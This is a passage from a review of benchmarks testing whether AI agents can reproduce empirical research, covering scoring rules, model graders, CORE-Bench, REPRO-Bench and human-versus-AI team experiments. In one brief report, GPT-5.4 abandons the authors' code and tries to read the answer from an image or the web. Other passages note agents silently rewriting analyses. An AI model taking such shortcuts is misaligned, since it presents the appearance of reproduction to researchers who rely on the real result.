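The same problem arises inside a table. Kohler and colleagues leave blank cells out of their main grades, so an agent that filled in one cell correctly and skipped the rest would get an A for the table. When they count blanks as F, a different system ranks first on whole papers. Counting every blank is not entirely fair either, since some of their replication packages lack part of the data. In another version of the grades, they count a blank only if at least one agent produced a number for that cell. This is a good compromise, although an agent's grade then depends partly on which other agents took the test.

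### Scoring a whole paper

Average scores give partial credit. The alternative is all-or-nothing scoring, in which a paper counts as reproduced only if every result passes. If an agent gets each of *n* results right with probability *q*, and its successes are independent, then

*probability of reproducing the whole paper = qⁿ*

The papers in Kohler and colleagues' set have an average of 296 table cells. If errors were independent, an agent that got 99 percent of cells right would reproduce all 296 only about 5 percent of the time (0.99²⁹⁶ ≈ 0.05). Errors cluster, so the real figure would be higher, but very few agents could pass a test that required every cell to match.

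Partial scores can be much higher than full reproduction rates, even for smaller tasks. In *PAPERBENCHX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested ten agent configurations on 93 reproduction tasks from 12 research areas. The best configuration had a partial score of 59 percent but fully reproduced only 13 tasks (14 percent). On 71 of the tasks, no configuration achieved a full reproduction.

All-or-nothing scoring suits a journal that wants to certify a paper, because one wrong number may be the paper's main finding. But it is a crude measure of ability, since an agent with one slip in an appendix scores the same as an agent that did nothing. Averages can give the main finding too little weight. Kohler and colleagues weight every cell in a table equally, so the main coefficient counts no more than the number of people in the sample. Only 36 percent of the cells in their tables are coefficients,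 and another 12 percent are numbers of observations. A benchmark builder could mark each paper's main results in advance and report a separate score for them.

### Marking by a language model

None of the numerical rules covers how the agent got its answer. A person reading the Stata script would see at once that the agent used matching, and a language model marking the script against a rubric, as in the Toronto study, may notice too.

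Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, use this approach for 310 tasks in which an agent has to recreate a figure from a paper on machine learning or AI for science. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without seeing the original figure, so that the rubric concentrates on the paper's claims. A second model, GPT-5.5, then gets ten minutes with the agent's code, its log and the original figure. It gives a score between 0 and 1 for each of five criteria, and the overall score is their average:

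*score = (visual match + support for the claim + faithful experiment + use of computing time + integrity) / 5*

Whether such scores mean anything depends on how well they agree with human judgment. Simple percentages exaggerate agreement, because two markers who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

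Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Model graders agree closely with humans on narrow questions with a checkable answer. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a model and a human agreed on 96 percent of 941 rubric decisions, with a kappa of about 0.90. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), which covers brain scan analysis, also reports 96 percent agreement on 272 verdicts that researchers checked by hand. The 11 disagreements each differed by one step on the scale, and the models tended to be too strict.

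A fairer standard for a model is how well people agree with one another. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) makes this comparison for finance reports, *BLUEX v2* (2026) for answers to Brazilian university entrance exams, and *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) for answers to questions about culture. Falck and colleagues asked 19 people who had a doctorate or were working toward one to rank six attempts at the same figure from best to worst.

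| Material | Statistic | Models with people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance reports, item by item | kappa | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Exam answers, item by item | kappa | 0.64 to 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Quality of answers about culture | correlation | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Attempts to recreate a figure | Kendall's tau | 0.19 | 0.30 |

The statistics differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. On finance reports, the models agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with one another. On exams, they agreed with people clearly less than people did with one another, and they graded too leniently. On culture, they reached 88 percent of the human level when judging the quality of an answer, but only 58 and 66 percent on two more subjective rubrics.

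The last row is the closest to empirical research and the least encouraging. Kendall's tau compares two rankings and runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). A value of 0.19 means the model and a person put about 60 percent of pairs in the same order, when guessing would give 50 percent. Two people agreed on about 65 percent of pairs. When the model marked the same attempts twice, its two rankings matched on about 83 percent of pairs, far more than its rankings matched a person's.

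These figures understate the usual agreement, because Falck and colleagues chose tasks on which their rubric-based marker and a simpler one disagreed. People sided with the rubric-based marker on 63 percent of the disputed pairs, which could be due to chance (p = 0.109). The rubric-based marker was more reliable when the gap between its scores was large. In a second study, Falck and colleagues selected cases in which it rated their own agent at least 0.2 points above both competitors. People ranked that agent first in 71 percent of those cases, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance.

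Agreement among several models is weaker evidence than it seems, since they may share the same biases. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clearer rubrics increased models' agreement with one another but not with people.

Kohler and colleagues prefer fixed rules because they find grading by models ambiguous and opaque. A fixed rule gives the same answer the same score every time, and anyone can recompute that score. Confident writing also can't change it. But fixed rules make the test narrower. Kohler and colleagues leave figures out of their main results because scoring them would require a model that can compare images.

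They do use a model to explain why an agent's numbers differ from the published ones, and human reviewers checked a sample of its work. The reviewers confirmed 49 of the 53 differences in analysis that the model had flagged as meaningful, but only 33 of its 49 labels for whether the agent or the paper was responsible. Of the other 16 labels, 10 were unclear rather than wrong.

For empirical tasks, it makes sense to use both a fixed rule and a model. The fixed rule can score the estimate, which models handle poorly when they mark a whole project. In Alexander's test with planted faults, a wrong headline result lowered the mark by only three points. A model can then answer specific questions about the code, such as whether it runs a regression on the propensity score and whether it uses all the eligible mothers. In the smoking exercise, those two questions would catch the matching script and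 the split sample. The variant would pass both questions, but its standard error would be marked wrong without a wide enough numerical tolerance or a second reference answer.

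## Can agents rerun the authors' own code?

Rerunning is the simplest kind of reproduction. The agent runs the authors' code on their data and reports a number from the output. The authors have already chosen the specification, so the task doesn't require knowledge of statistical concepts such as fixed effects.

The best scores on this task have risen from about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly 100 percent in 2026, although the tests changed over that period.

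### Why old code fails on a new computer

The work consists mostly of repairs. Alizadeh and colleagues list the problems that stopped OpenAI's Codex agent in their social science packages:

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Fixed file path | the script looks for its data in D:/Dropbox/, a folder on the author's computer |
| Changed software | the code uses a command that version 2 of the Python package pandas no longer has |
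| Undeclared package | an R script uses functions from the package dplyr without loading it |
| Missing program | the authors wrote their code for Stata, and the computer doesn't have Stata |
| Interactive code | the script crashes unless RStudio, a program for editing R code, is open |
| Missing folder | the script tries to save its results in a folder that doesn't exist |

None of these repairs requires a decision about statistics, but a careless repair can change the analysis. Suppose the tutoring study's cleaning script crashes on the line that drops pupils with many absences. If an agent deletes that line, the regression will run, but it will include pupils the study meant to exclude.

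The agent also has to find the right number in the output, which may contain dozens of tables and figures.

### CORE-Bench

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test of whether agents can rerun authors' code. It uses 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine from CodeOcean, a website that hosts research code together with a working software environment. The team started from 5,090 packages and kept only those with Python or R code that ran in under 45 minutes with a fairly simple command and gave stable results.

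Each paper appears at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the agent gets the finished output and only has to find the answers in it. At the middle level, it gets a Dockerfile, which contains instructions for rebuilding the original software environment. At the hardest level, it gets the README, the code and the data, and has to install everything itself.

The best agent in the September 2024 paper, CORE-Agent, solved 60 percent of the tasks at the easiest level and 21 percent at the hardest. (Alizadeh and colleagues give the second figure as 19 percent.) CORE-Agent is a version of the general-purpose AutoGPT adapted to the test, and it ran on GPT-4o. Software installation explains only some of its failures, since it failed 40 percent of the tasks at the easiest level, where it was given the code's output.

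An agent solves a task only if it answers every question about the paper correctly. A few results vary from run to run because the code uses random numbers, so Siegel and colleagues ran each package three times and accept any answer inside a 95 percent prediction interval, the range in which a further run should fall. The standard formula for *n* runs is

*mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the runs and *t* is 4.30 for three runs, which gives the mean plus or minus about 5*s*. One of Alizadeh and colleagues' candidate tasks produced 2.32, 2.34 and 2.38 in three runs. Under this rule, any answer from about 2.2 to 2.5 would be correct. They excluded the task instead, because the three results were not identical.

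Scores on the hardest level rose slowly at first and then very fast. In August 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 reached 51 percent in CORE-Agent. In December 2025, the benchmark's builders reported in the post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Opus 4.5 had scored 78 percent in the Claude Code scaffold, and 95 percent after they corrected grading errors by hand. The same model had scored 42 percent in CORE-Agent.

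The latest scores come from June 2026. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed faulty tasks, added ten new ones and released the resulting 39 tasks as CORE-Bench v1.1.

| Model | Scaffold | Score on v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CORE-Agent | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenCode | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 (medium reasoning) | Codex | 95% |
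| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning) | OpenCode | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 (medium reasoning) | CORE-Agent | 51% |

With 39 tasks, a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as 91 percent, so the ranking of the top agents is weak evidence of which is best. Nadgir and colleagues also ran Codex on 19 tasks from other fields, mainly engineering and physics, and two of the 12 configurations solved all of them. Only two of the 19 tasks are from economics, so these results are weak evidence of performance on economics packages.

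### How strong agents still fail

Nadgir and colleagues classified the 56 failures in ten of these runs. The largest group, 18 failures, were wrong calculations or wrong quantities, and 14 of those were in CORE-Agent. In another 14, the agent ran out of time after one failed repair after another. Only six were simply failures to install software, all in OpenCode.

One task was to report an accuracy score from a study that combined several kinds of data to classify drugs. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 computed all four of the study's scores but reported the wrong one. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 couldn't install a package, so it rewrote the analysis with different preprocessing and got a different number. In OpenCode, GPT-5.4 also hit a package conflict, but it wrote a small substitute for the one component it needed, then ran the authors' code and got the right answer.

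Across the runs, agents that found and fixed the cause of an error succeeded 95 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for agents that abandoned the authors' code and wrote their own. The gap was just as large (96 against 68 percent) on the 26 papers where some runs repaired the code and others rewrote it, which suggests that it does not arise just because agents rewrite the most badly broken packages.

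Agents are poor at judging whether they have succeeded. Five models run repeatedly in Codex passed 93 percent of the time but reported an average confidence of 32 percent. Their confidence fell as error messages accumulated, although the number of errors was unrelated to success. A journal could not use these ratings to decide which results a person should check.

### Judging whether a paper reproduces

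CORE-Bench treats the code's output as correct, whether or not it matches the published paper. A journal also needs to know whether the two agree and whether the code contains mistakes. *REPRO-Bench*, from July 2025, tests this on 112 social science papers. The agent gets the paper, the replication package and a list of the main findings, and rates the paper's reproducibility from 1 to 4:

| Rating | Meaning | Papers |
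|---|---|---|
| 1 | the main findings don't reproduce | 20 |
| 2 | the code has minor errors or inconsistencies | 36 |
| 3 | the paper has minor reporting errors | 8 |
| 4 | the main findings reproduce fully | 48 |

One paper with a rating of 3 reports 3.9 where the code gives 3.848. The authors apparently rounded to 3.85 and then to 3.9. Papers with a rating of 2 are harder to recognize because code with a mistake can print exactly the published number, so an agent has to read the code to find the mistake.

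The builders tested three existing agents, all running on the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and then improved CORE-Agent with extra instructions to make REPRO-Agent. REPRO-Agent had the best accuracy, 36.6 percent, against 21.4 percent for CORE-Agent. The builders compare these figures with the 25 percent expected from random guessing. But giving every paper a 4 would beat all of the agents, because it would be right for 48 of the 112 papers, or 43 percent.

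| | Gave a valid rating | Correct, all papers | Correct, where valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 61% | 21% | 34% |
| CORE-Agent | 46% | 21% | 46% |
| REPRO-Agent | 93% | 37% | 39% |
| Always answering 4 | 100% | 43% | 43% |

The last column, which is the second divided by the first, shows where the improvement came from. REPRO-Agent's instructions told it to write down a provisional rating at the start, so it nearly always had an answer to submit. Its valid ratings were correct no more often than CORE-Agent's. (The third existing agent, SWE-Agent, got 11 percent of all papers right even when the builders counted ratings that it had saved in the wrong folder.)

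When agents gave a fully reproducible paper the lowest rating, the most common cause was a file in an unexpected folder. In one package, AutoGPT and CORE-Agent concluded that data were missing without searching for them. When agents made the opposite mistake, they had often skipped part of the work. Agents inspected the code and also compared the results with the paper in only 42 percent of those cases.

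These agents all ran on GPT-4o, so their scores say little about current ones.

### SocSci-Repro-Bench

In June 2026, Alizadeh and colleagues reported how two newer agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, did on their 221 tasks. Both models date from early 2026. The tasks come from 54 papers in political science, psychology, sociology and communication, with two to seven tasks per paper. The agents could install software but not search the web, and they received a note on which scripts to run and which to skip.

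| Average of three runs | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks correct | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Papers with every task correct | 78.0% | 35.8% |
| Tasks without an answer | 0% | 17.8% |
| Tasks correct, where the agent gave an answer | 93.4% | 75.5% |

The rates for papers are lower because a paper counts as failed if any of its answers is wrong. In an average run, Claude Code got about 15 tasks wrong across about 12 papers, so nearly every mistake was in a different paper. Codex's mistakes were more concentrated, with about 84 wrong tasks in about 35 papers.

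All of Claude Code's mistakes were silent failures, meaning that the run seemed to work but gave a wrong answer. Slightly more than half of Codex's mistakes were also silent. In the rest, Codex gave no answer, which happened on 39 percent of Stata tasks, 25 percent of Python tasks and 10 percent of R tasks. The Python tasks come from at most 11 papers and the Stata tasks from a similarly small number, so a few difficult replication packages could easily explain these differences between languages.

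The two agents' scores are not entirely comparable because they received different instructions. Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to run the existing code and change it only if strictly necessary. Codex solved only 47 percent of the tasks with the same prompt, so they gave it a longer one with a list of common problems and an instruction to write a new script, converting any Stata code to R. This raised its score by 15 points, but it also meant that Codex sometimes re-implemented the analysis instead of rerunning the code, which gives an agent more chances to change the analysis by accident.

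Other results suggest that 62 percent understates what GPT-5.3-Codex can do. Nadgir and colleagues ran the same model in Codex on CORE-Bench v1.1, and it solved 38 of 39 tasks. CORE-Bench's packages come from CodeOcean and are tidier than most, which explains some of the difference. But Codex also scored only 76.5 percent on the anonymized CORE-Bench papers that Alizadeh and colleagues used, so Alizadeh's set-up, including the prompt and the restrictions on the agent, probably lowered its score. When Alizadeh and colleagues later tested the effect of access to the paper and a differently framed prompt, the share of tasks that Codex left unanswered fell almost to zero.

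### Human teams with and without AI

These tests show how often agents succeed but not whether people would do better. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, compared the two in an experiment with 288 researchers, from master's students to professors. They held seven one-day events between February and November 2024 and randomly assigned participants to 103 teams, most with three members. Each team received a paper and its replication package and had seven hours to reproduce a few selected results, look for coding errors and propose two robustness checks, which are additional analyses that test whether a finding holds up.

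The teams worked under three sets of rules:

- Human-only teams could not use AI.
- AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked.
- AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT. They could not read the paper, the code or the data themselves. They uploaded the files, asked ChatGPT to do the work, and could run code on their own computers only if ChatGPT had supplied it.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
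|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduction | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major coding errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor coding errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

AI assistance made no measurable difference to whether teams reproduced the results or how long they took. AI-assisted teams took 11 minutes longer on average than human-only teams, a difference that could be due to chance. In later focus groups, however, members of the AI-assisted teams said that ChatGPT had sped up their work.

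Human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors as AI-assisted teams, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006 after adjustment for team composition and event). ChatGPT may have drawn people's attention away from the code, though the experiment can't confirm that. Across all three groups, the average team missed 85 percent of the errors the organizers already knew about.

The 37 percent for AI-led teams is the study's estimate of what AI could do on its own. It represents 13 of 35 teams, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 23 to 54 percent, or wider, since the teams shared only 12 papers. The AI was ChatGPT with GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which could run Python but not Stata or R, the languages of the replication packages. When a script failed on a team's computer, a person who wasn't allowed to look at the code had to copy the error message into the chat.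 A modern scaffold does this automatically within seconds. Brodeur and colleagues call the result a lower bound on what a fully developed system could achieve.

Nadgir and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with a modern agent. Five of the researchers, all with master's degrees in data science, tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 machine learning and social science papers. They made 25 attempts by hand and 25 with GPT-5.4 in Codex. The attempts by hand took 2.1 times as long as those with Codex. Five attempts by hand reached the three-hour limit, and none with Codex did. In 19 of the 25 attempts with Codex, the agent did all the work.

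That is 76 percent, about twice the rate of the AI-led teams, but the two figures measure different things. Brodeur and colleagues had reproduced every selected result beforehand and counted an attempt as successful only if it matched that result. Nadgir and colleagues deliberately included two papers with known discrepancies and did not check whether the final numbers were right. The speed-up is the more reliable finding, although the participants were also the study's authors and knew when they were using the agent.

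Agents are also cheap. Brodeur and colleagues cite an estimate of about $365 for reproducing one study from a leading economics journal. According to the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code attempted all 45 tasks for $87, just under $2 each. A CORE-Bench task covers only a few results from a paper, and a person still has to check the answer, so the real saving is smaller than the difference between these figures.

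### Better models, better scaffolds or cleaner tests?

No two of these studies used the same tasks, so the difference between the 37 percent from 2024 and the 93 percent from 2026 is not a reliable measure of progress in AI. The 2024 figure is for whole assignments that teams completed by chatting with GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and the 2026 figure is for single questions about packages that had worked three times in a row.

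CORE-Bench comes closest to a constant test. Its scores allow a rough breakdown of the rise since 2024, but the result depends on the order of the steps:

| Route | Step | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, in CORE-Agent | 21% to 42% | 21 |
| A | CORE-Agent to Claude Code | 42% to 78% | 36 |
| A | original grading to corrected grading | 78% to 95% | 17 |
| B | GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, in CORE-Agent | 21% to 42% | 21 |
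| B | original tasks to v1.1 | 42% to 82% | 40 |
| B | CORE-Agent to Claude Code | 82% to 90% | 8 |

On route A, the new scaffold adds 36 points and the corrections add 17. On route B, the cleaner tasks add 40 points and the scaffold adds only 8. Neither route is a controlled comparison, because only 29 of the 39 tasks in v1.1 come from the original 45, and CORE-Agent's builders moved it from AutoGPT to a different software library after 2024. Still, cleaner tests clearly account for a substantial part of the rise on either route.

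The value of a scaffold also depends on the model. Moving from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score on the original tasks by 36 points but lowered Opus 4.1's by nine. The builders suggested in December 2025 that newer Claude models might be tuned to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions might hinder more capable models. Opus 4.6 then solved every v1.1 task with CORE-Agent and missed three with Claude Code, which counts against both explanations, at least for Claude. GPT-5.4, however, worked very poorly with CORE-Agent. Most of its failures there began when it abandoned the authors' code and tried to read the answer from an image or find it on the web, or when it calculated the wrong quantity.

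Models have also improved. In Codex, at the same reasoning setting, GPT-5 solved 33 of the 39 tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 37 of them. The gain since GPT-4o is probably much larger, but none of these studies measured it under constant conditions. That would require running GPT-4o on v1.1 in one of the current scaffolds.

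## Can agents write the analysis themselves?

Without the authors' code, an agent has to write its own. How hard that is depends on how many decisions other people have already made. A tester could turn the tutoring study into a task in four ways:

| What the agent receives | What it still has to decide |
|---|---|
| "Regress score on tutored with school fixed effects", and the pupil file | how to write the code |
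| the paper's methods, the schools' raw records and a results table with blank cells | how to build the dataset and fill gaps in the description |
| "Does tutoring raise math scores?", and the pupil file | which design, controls and estimate suit the question |
| the published claim that tutoring raises scores | which other pupils to study, how to study them and whether the claim holds up |

Researchers have tested agents at each of these levels.

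### With full instructions

Galiani and colleagues tested the first level with their 40 coding tasks. In the current abstract, which covers six models, chatbots succeed 84 percent of the time and agents 97 percent. In an earlier version, which covered two models, the rates were 79 percent for chatbots and 97 percent for agents.

Most of the gain came from letting the chatbot revise its script. The rest came from using the full agent, which also decides when to stop. Agents' results depended less than chatbots' on the programming language and on having a related code example in the prompt, and they varied less between models. Agent runs cost 3.4 times as much, but each additional correct answer cost only $0.02 to $1.13, depending on the model.

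The abstract also says that agents removed about half of the silent failures, so if the remaining 3 percent are all silent, the chatbots had roughly 6 percent silent failures and 10 percent loud ones. Among scripts that finished, the share with a wrong value would then have fallen from about 7 percent to 3 percent. That is a real improvement, but a researcher who uses an agent gets almost no warning when something goes wrong.

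A success rate of 97 percent also depends on the tasks. In *DARE* (2026), ten models attempted statistical tasks in R as agents, taking about ten steps per task on average, but only 318 of 1,000 runs were correct. With a search tool that finds R functions suited to the data, 622 were correct. Wrong numerical or statistical results were the most common failure with and without the tool. These models are much newer than GPT-4o, so *DARE* provides better evidence than the Hong Kong study that agents benefit from help finding the right function.

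### With a methods description

Kohler and colleagues give the agent less. They started with 109 papers that the Institute for Replication had examined and kept the 59 whose results reproduced perfectly. Of those, 54 had enough data, and 48 of the 54 had tables that a model could extract. The work then goes through four steps:

1. **Extraction.** A language model reads the paper and writes a description of its methods, including the data sources, the filters, the construction of variables and the regression formula behind each column. It leaves out all results. Other model calls copy the 222 results tables, blank out the numbers and select the data files.
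2. **Re-implementation.** The agent reads the description, explores the data and writes one Python script per table to fill in the blanks.
3. **Evaluation.** A program compares each cell with the published number.
4. **Explanation.** Another agent compares the two sets of code and looks for the cause of each discrepancy. It attributes the largest share to gaps or errors in the papers' descriptions.

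The second step is easier with the extracted description than it would be with the paper, because the description lists the exact rows and columns of each table and the specification for each column. The agent therefore rarely has to choose a method, but it does have to prepare the data and translate the analysis into Python, which is not the main language of any of the original packages.

Kohler and colleagues tested seven combinations of model and scaffold. The share of coefficients with the right sign ranged from 75 to 91 percent, and the three best systems all reached at least 85 percent. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode did best, with more than 80 percent of its coefficients within 1.96 original standard errors of the published ones. The worst system had more than half of its coefficients within that range.

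These percentages leave out blank cells, and some systems left many:

| Scaffold and model | All cells filled | Coefficients filled | Standard errors filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 90% | 88% | 90% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 86% | 86% | 84% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 85% | 84% | 80% |
| Codex, GPT-5.3 Codex | 81% | 77% | 73% |
| mini-SWE-agent, GLM-5 | 77% | 84% | 64% |
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.4 | 76% | 79% | 57% |
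| OpenCode, GLM-5 | 66% | 67% | 55% |

If blanks count as failures, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode got the right sign for about 78 percent of the coefficients (0.86 × 0.91) and came within 1.96 standard errors for roughly 70 percent. The same model in mini-SWE-agent got the right sign for about 59 percent, which is worse than guessing "positive" every time.

Grades for whole tables and papers are much lower. The best system for each measure earned an A on about a quarter of the tables and a fifth of the papers. Counting both As and Bs, the highest shares were 60 percent of tables and 63 percent of papers.

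The grades are lower partly because the standard is stricter. Suppose a paper reports a coefficient of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.04, and the agent gets 0.17. The gap of 0.07 is 1.75 standard errors, so the agent passes the first test, but it is also 70 percent of the original coefficient, which earns an E. A table needs an average of at least 4.5 points for an A, so one with half As and half Bs only just qualifies. The low grades therefore show that agents seldom reproduce a whole table almost exactly, although they often reach a similar conclusion about a coefficient.

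People also find this hard. Miske and colleagues' human analysts got exact matches in 43 percent of cases, though that figure isn't directly comparable with the share of papers that earned an A because the papers and the scoring differ.

### Scaffolds and effort

The best scaffold depends on the model. GPT-5.4 filled in more cells in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5, an open-weight model, filled in fewer. A benchmark that tests every model in one scaffold may therefore rank them partly by how well they suit that scaffold.

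GPT-5.4 in OpenCode also made more than twice as many tool calls as the other systems, many of them to read files and run code. It used more tokens (the units of text that models process), took longer and cost more. Kohler and colleagues compared runs on the same paper to check whether effort explains performance. Using twice as many tokens was associated with a paper grade 0.17 points higher on the five-point scale. After they also accounted for which system made the run, the difference was 0.10 points and could be due to chance (p = 0.099).

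Much of the link between effort and performance comes from differences between systems rather than from extra tokens. The comparison can't establish cause and effect because each agent determines how long it works. Testing for a causal effect would require running the same agent with different token budgets.

Similar doubts apply to other comparisons. Agents did better on tables of descriptive statistics than on tables of results, as expected, since averages require fewer decisions. They also did better on political science papers than on economics papers, but the Institute for Replication did not select the papers at random. Small differences between agents deserve little weight because the same agent's coefficients can vary a good deal from run to run. In a small check for leakage, agents' results did not differ significantly between older and newer papers.

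### With only a question

At the next level, the agent has to choose the method. *CauSciBench* (Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 300 questions about causal effects and removes any mention of the method.

One example comes from a 1993 study by the economist David Card. The model gets data on young American men from 1976, a description of each column and the question "What is the effect of education on earnings?" People who study longer may differ from others in ambition or family background, so a simple regression could be misleading. The reference method is instrumental variables, and the instrument is whether a man's county has a four-year college. The question doesn't hint at this method, so the model has to recognize that the column *nearc4* can serve as the instrument. The reference answer is 0.132, with a standard error of 0.049. Because the outcome is the logarithm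 of wages, this means each extra year of education raises wages by about 14 percent.

The source of the reference answer depends on the kind of question:

| Kind of question | Reference method | Reference estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Published studies | the method used in the paper | the paper's result, after the builders re-created the analysis in Python |
| Textbook examples and well-known datasets | the method attached to the existing question | the existing answer |
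| Simulated data | the method that suits the model behind the simulation | the effect built into the simulation |

Only the simulated data have a known true effect. For the published studies, a model scores well if it makes the same choice as the original researchers.

The main measure of method choice is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100. It is high only if a model chooses a method in most of the cases that call for it and rarely in other cases. GPT-5-mini averaged 82 on the textbook questions, 82 on the simulated data and only 54 on the published studies, which have more variables, messier data and more complicated designs.

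On the published studies, four OpenAI models scored as follows:

| Model | Method (F1) | Treatment variable | Outcome variable | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 18 | 84% | 93% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 78% | 95% | 49% |
| GPT-5-mini | 54 | 79% | 95% | 55% |
| o3 | 65 | 83% | 95% | 52% |

The models named the right outcome more than 90 percent of the time, but they did much worse on the method and the controls, which determine whether the estimate measures a causal effect. They often defaulted to OLS, especially the smaller models. All four models are now old, and method scores rise steeply from the weakest to the strongest, so current models would probably do better.

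Acharya and colleagues also compared ways of prompting the models. On the published studies, GPT-5-mini did best when the prompt simply asked for an answer, scoring 61. It scored 52 with ReAct, a loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result. On simulated data, ReAct had the lowest score of the four prompting strategies. Galiani and colleagues found the opposite for coding, plausibly because a failed script returns an error message, while an OLS regression runs without error on data that call for instrumental variables. Unfinished runs, which were common for o3 in this loop, may also account for some of the loss.

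*Causal AI Scientist* describes an agent designed for this problem. It chooses a method with a fixed decision tree, then runs diagnostic tests and can switch methods before it estimates the effect. For example, if the agent uses living near a college to estimate how education affects wages, the tests can show whether living near a college barely affects education, but they can't prove that it affects wages only through education, which the method also requires. Judging that requires knowledge of how people and labor markets behave.

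### Right estimates from the wrong design

Acharya and colleagues count an estimate as correct if it is within 5 percent of the reference, but their poster reports no accuracy figures for estimates. Sawarni and colleagues score both the design and the estimate on their 174 questions. GPT-5.3 could write and run Python code, and it had to fill in a form with the design, the variables and details such as the instrument or the cut-off.

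| Design | Questions | Right design | Every detail right | Median gap in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 67 | 94% | 60% | 10% |
| Regression discontinuity | 44 | 95% | 11% | 21% |
| Instrumental variables | 22 | 86% | 36% | 50% |
| Control variables only | 40 | 40% | 30% | 4% |
| All, including one randomized trial | 174 | 81% | 38% | 13.5% |

The model got every detail of the design right for only 38 percent of the questions, yet 83 percent of its estimates were inside the reference's 95 percent confidence interval. Its estimate and the reference showed significant effects in opposite directions in only two cases. A test that scored only the estimates would have overstated how often the model designed the analysis correctly.

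The 38 percent rate is probably too low, however. In 28 of the 44 regression discontinuity questions, the model chose the right design but called the result a "local average treatment effect" instead of a "conditional average treatment effect". Economists often describe the effect at a cut-off as local. If those answers had no other faults, accepting the label would raise the overall rate to 54 percent.

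The low score for control variables has a similar explanation. All 24 wrong designs in that category come from a single misunderstanding, in which the model took a dataset on home visits to infants for a randomized trial. The model chose the right design for 141 of the other 150 questions, or 94 percent. The mistake had little effect on the numbers, presumably because adjusting for the families' traits barely changes the estimate in these data.

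The errors with instrumental variables are more serious, since the median estimate was off by half. One question is how having more sisters affects men's attitudes to gender roles. Parents who have more children may differ in other ways, so the original study uses the sex of the next-younger sibling, which is close to random, as an instrument for the share of sisters. GPT-5.3 identified the treatment and the outcome correctly but overlooked the instrument and relied on control variables, a research design error that better code would not fix.

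Even these tests start from data somebody else has chosen. *InterveneBench* criticizes CauSciBench for this and argues that it also leaves out the design of assumptions and scientific interpretation. The first criticism applies equally to Sawarni and colleagues. An agent that finds a column called *nearc4* in a file of eight variables has a strong hint that somebody thought it worth including.

### With new data

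*ReplicatorBench*, presented at the KDD 2026 conference, covers the last level. It contains 39 claims from published papers that human teams had already tested on new data. In 19 of these cases, agents can search for the data themselves. Each human team preregistered its study by writing down the planned analysis and the criteria for success beforehand. Of the 39 claims, 20 met the criteria and 19 did not.

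The failures are important because an agent that always confirmed the original claim would be right only 51 percent of the time. The Center for Open Science explains in *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) that agents have to recognize when a result does not hold. A test made only of papers that reproduce never requires this.

The benchmark divides a replication into three stages (extraction, generation and interpretation) with 3,128 checkpoints:

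| Stage | What the agent does | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction: information | records 24 facts about the original claim, data, method and results | 936 |
| Extraction: search | finds new data on the web | 86 |
| Generation: design | writes a plan with 30 parts | 1,170 |
| Generation: execution | sets up the software and runs the analysis | 390 |
| Interpretation | compares the new results with the original ones in 13 respects | 507 |
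| Verdict | decides whether the claim met the criteria | 39 |

A program checks the search results and the verdicts. GPT-4o marks everything else, mostly against the human team's documents. The builders tested four models in their own scaffold:

| | GPT-5 | o3 | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 64 | 61 | 58 | 63 |
| Found at least one data source | 63% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
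| Found every data source | 16% | 16% | 11% | 16% |
| Design | 79 | 84 | 77 | 69 |
| Execution | 95 | 95 | 80 | 69 |
| Interpretation | 91 | 95 | 82 | 87 |
| Same verdict as the human team | 77% | 67% | 62% | 49% |

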